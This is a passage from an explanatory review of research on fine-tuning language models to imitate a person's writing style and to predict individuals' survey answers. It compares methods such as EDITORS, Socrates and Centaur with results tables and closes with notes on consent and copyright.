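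1. The software runs the model on the person's old texts and records its errors. If the nurse wrote "ugh" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.02, the error for "ugh" is +0.98, and the errors for all other words are negative.
2. It estimates how a correction in the old text should affect the new one. To do this, it randomly switches off parts of the network several times and observes whether the predictions in the two texts change together.
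3. It adds the estimated corrections to the scores for the next token in the new text.

In symbols, the new scores are

z′ = z + η Σ M r

where z is the original scores, r is the errors at each position in the old text, M is the estimated link between the two texts, and η sets the strength of the correction.

The method performed nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning with less than 7 percent of the computation. When Qwen3-8B wrote titles for research papers, the method scored 0.440 on single-word overlap with the real title, compared with 0.461 for fine-tuning and 0.372 for examples in the prompt. It had the best average score across the three writing tasks.

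These tasks come from LaMP, whose scores barely measure style. The study is therefore good evidence that the method approximates fine-tuning with fewer resources, but weak evidence that either approach captures how an ordinary person writes.

*EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different problem, which is that ordinary fine-tuning learns a person's topics as well as their style. A model trained on the nurse's emails might learn her clipped openings, but it might also mention the flooded basement in a birthday message or repeat whole passages from its training data. Memorization is probably a greater risk with a small archive if training goes through the same few texts many times.

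Their method first has a language model rewrite the training texts as plain statements, which keep the facts but lose most of the style. The researchers train a temporary adapter on these statements and find the input directions it relies on most. They treat those directions as representing content and remove them from the model's activations:

x′ = x − VVᵀx

The columns of V are the content directions. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the content direction is (1, 0), removing that direction from the activation leaves (0, 4). The researchers then train a new adapter on the person's original texts, with the content directions removed from the activations, and discard the temporary adapter.

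Wang and colleagues report that this matches style more closely than the methods they compared it with, copies less from the training texts, and follows the requested content better. But style and content can only be partly separated. A nurse's abbreviations, for example, are both part of her style and a sign of what she is writing about.

### Training on hundreds of thousands of people

To predict survey answers, researchers usually train one model on many people. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose, SocSci210, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. The fine-tuned models are called Socrates. Each prompt gives the model a participant's demographics, the version of the experiment they saw, and a question.

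The researchers compared two types of training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each participant's actual answer. Preference optimization trains the model to favor the participant's answer over someone else's answer to the same question. The researchers trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40.

The table shows the results for the new studies. Distance measures how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move along a 0-to-1 scale to match the human distribution, so lower is better.

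| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, preference optimization | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Resampled human answers | | 0.125 |

The untuned model's distributions were no better than those from uniform guessing. Supervised fine-tuning brought its distributions much closer to people's but made individual predictions less accurate. This is the conflict described earlier between realistic variety and accuracy about each person.

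Training the model on explanations as well as human answers gave worse scores on both measures for new studies than training on the answers alone. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation for each answer after seeing it. A plausible explanation for someone's choice apparently doesn't help much in predicting other choices.

### How new the question is

Kolluri and colleagues also varied how different the test was from the training data. The next table shows Llama-3-8B before and after supervised fine-tuning.

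| What was new in the test | Accuracy | Distance | Distance for resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of a known experiment | 71.0% → 74.2% | 0.219 → 0.077 | 0.090 |
| A question in a known study | 71.7% → 71.7% | 0.224 → 0.125 | 0.086 |
| The whole study | 70.3% → 69.1% | 0.219 → 0.153 | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning helped most when the training data included people's answers to the same question in a slightly different experiment. The model then matched the human distribution better than a random resample of the human answers did. But if a new version of an experiment barely changes people's answers, the model can do well just by repeating the distribution it learned from the other versions.

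The result is still useful to a researcher who wants to try a new message on a familiar question. Training also generalized to new people in familiar studies. Preference optimization on 10 percent of the participants raised accuracy for people outside the training data from 71 to 75 percent. Adding more participants improved it little further, though the researchers suspect that larger models would gain more from the extra data.

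Ahn and colleagues tested whether the Socrates models had learned how individuals differ. They used de-meaned R², which excludes success at predicting each question's average answer.

| Model | Studies used in training | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

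The supervised model lost about nine tenths of its score on new studies. The correlation between its average answers and the human averages also fell, from 0.905 on the training studies to 0.496 on the new ones. The model seems to have learned much more about particular questions than about people.

The 7.57 percent may overstate even that success, because the model had trained on answers from those studies, so some of the score could come from memorization. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini also doesn't isolate what fine-tuning added. That would require comparing the Socrates models with an untuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, the model they started from. Still, neither Socrates model clearly beat an ordinary commercial model at telling people apart in a new study.

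### More variety, but not the right variety

Two other datasets allow a direct comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. For the mega-study, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the original Twin-2K-500 survey and then had it predict their answers in its new studies. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people from Twin-2K-500 and tested it within that dataset. Ahn and colleagues scored both models.

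| Measure | Mega-study | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread compared with people | 63% → 93% | 58% → 72% |
| Correlation between model and human item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, in points | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in percentage points | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |

After fine-tuning, the answers in the mega-study varied almost as much as people's did (first row), but they contained less than half as much information about how a particular person would answer a particular question. In Twin-2K-500, recovery of this information fell by about 90 percent.

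Some of the damage from fine-tuning in the mega-study may be specific to one version of the model, which Peng and colleagues reported followed instructions less well afterward. Another fine-tuned version, which had to answer in a fixed format, had an average error of only 9.5 points, compared with 8.7 for a similar untuned model. But its de-meaned R² was still lower, at 1.85 percent compared with 3.05 percent, so poor formatting can't fully explain the loss of individual signal.

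The training examples may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues gave the model a participant's survey questions and trained it to reproduce the answers. This could teach a model that people vary without teaching it to predict each person's answers from their record. It is harder to tell whether this applies to Twin-2K-500, because Toubia and colleagues don't report which people they trained on or the exact training objective.

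Training on psychology experiments did not help a model simulate individuals in the mega-study either. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments. Fine-tuning consistently made its simulations more accurate, although the share of variation it captured ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the task. But when Centaur was given summaries of mega-study participants, its de-meaned R² was 0.20 percent, about the same as the 0.18 percent for a Llama model without this training.

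### Where fine-tuning did help individuals

Park and colleagues got a much better result by fine-tuning on many people, using the interviews and survey records they had collected. They trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Each training prompt contained one participant's interview and other survey answers, and the model had to produce that participant's answers to the target questions. They trained on four fifths of the participants, predicted the answers of the rest, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone.

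| Method | Accuracy on survey questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen, untuned, with interviews and surveys | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, untuned, with interviews and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with interviews and surveys | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points and made it more accurate than Claude, which was given the same information in its prompt. The model fine-tuned with only demographic information about each person was only slightly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Both fine-tuned models were trained on other people's answers to the target questions, so the 13-point difference between them comes from having more information about each person.

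Like the decision trees mentioned earlier, the fine-tuned model was trained on about 840 other people's answers to the test questions themselves, which gave it an advantage over the prompted models. The result shows that fine-tuning works well for filling in missing answers to a question that many others have already answered, but not that it would work as well on a new question.

The fine-tuned model's success with experiments has the same limitation, because it had trained on other participants' responses to the same five experiments. Its median treatment effect was the right size, while Claude's simulations exaggerated the typical effect nearly fivefold. But the fine-tuned model also predicted no effect in one experiment and an effect twice the real size in another, which the median doesn't show.

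In the economic games, the fine-tuned model achieved a lower error by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so this is not good evidence that it captured differences between people. Its average error was 0.24, compared with 0.29 for Claude with the same inputs and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. On average, it gave 90 percent of the money in both the trust game and the public goods game, while people gave 68 and 74 percent.

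The model trained on demographics gave every participant the same answer in all five games and still had an error of only 0.25. A constant answer can have a lower error than the average because absolute error is smallest at the median, which can be far from the average when many people make an extreme choice. Neither model's lower error therefore shows that it can tell generous people from selfish ones.

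### Why style and opinions need different data

The results for style and opinions look less contradictory given what a person's own data contain. Every page the nurse writes contains many examples of her punctuation, sentence length and favorite phrases. A model can learn these habits from her texts alone because they will appear again in her next email, even on a new topic.

A person may express an opinion only once in their texts, or never. Someone could write five hundred emails about shifts and family visits without mentioning gun laws, and training on them repeatedly won't add the missing opinion. The model has to infer it from other facts about the person, and it can learn how those facts relate to the opinion only from other people's data. The survey methods therefore need both a record of the person that bears on the question and answers from many others, from which the model learns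 how to use that record.

Fine-tuning with demographics provides the second kind of data but very little of the first. Training on a novelist's complete works provides a lot of the first kind about style, but it covers opinions only as far as the books express them. None of these studies tested whether a model that had learned an author's style could also predict that author's answers to new questions, though readers might easily think it could if the voice were convincing.

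For both methods, success also depends on how close the new task is to the training data. The novelists' models were trained on literary books and wrote literary excerpts, so we don't know whether they could write a convincing email to an insurer. For survey questions, Park and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside the training set, and suggest that a model of people in general would need very broad data about human behavior.

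### Permission

Collecting more data per person makes consent more important. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to the use of their data only for academic research, and the researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. One advantage of separate adapters is that a company could delete the nurse's adapter if she changed her mind. If her interview had helped to train a shared model, the company might have to retrain the model without it to remove its influence.

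US copyright law does not protect style as a separate element, so authors may have little control over imitations of theirs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 writers from their study that they had preferred AI-generated excerpts, then interviewed them. Many saw the technology as a threat to their livelihoods and wanted publishers to disclose AI use and authors to have stronger legal protection. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to fair use, because cheap imitations that readers prefer could compete with the books the model learned from.
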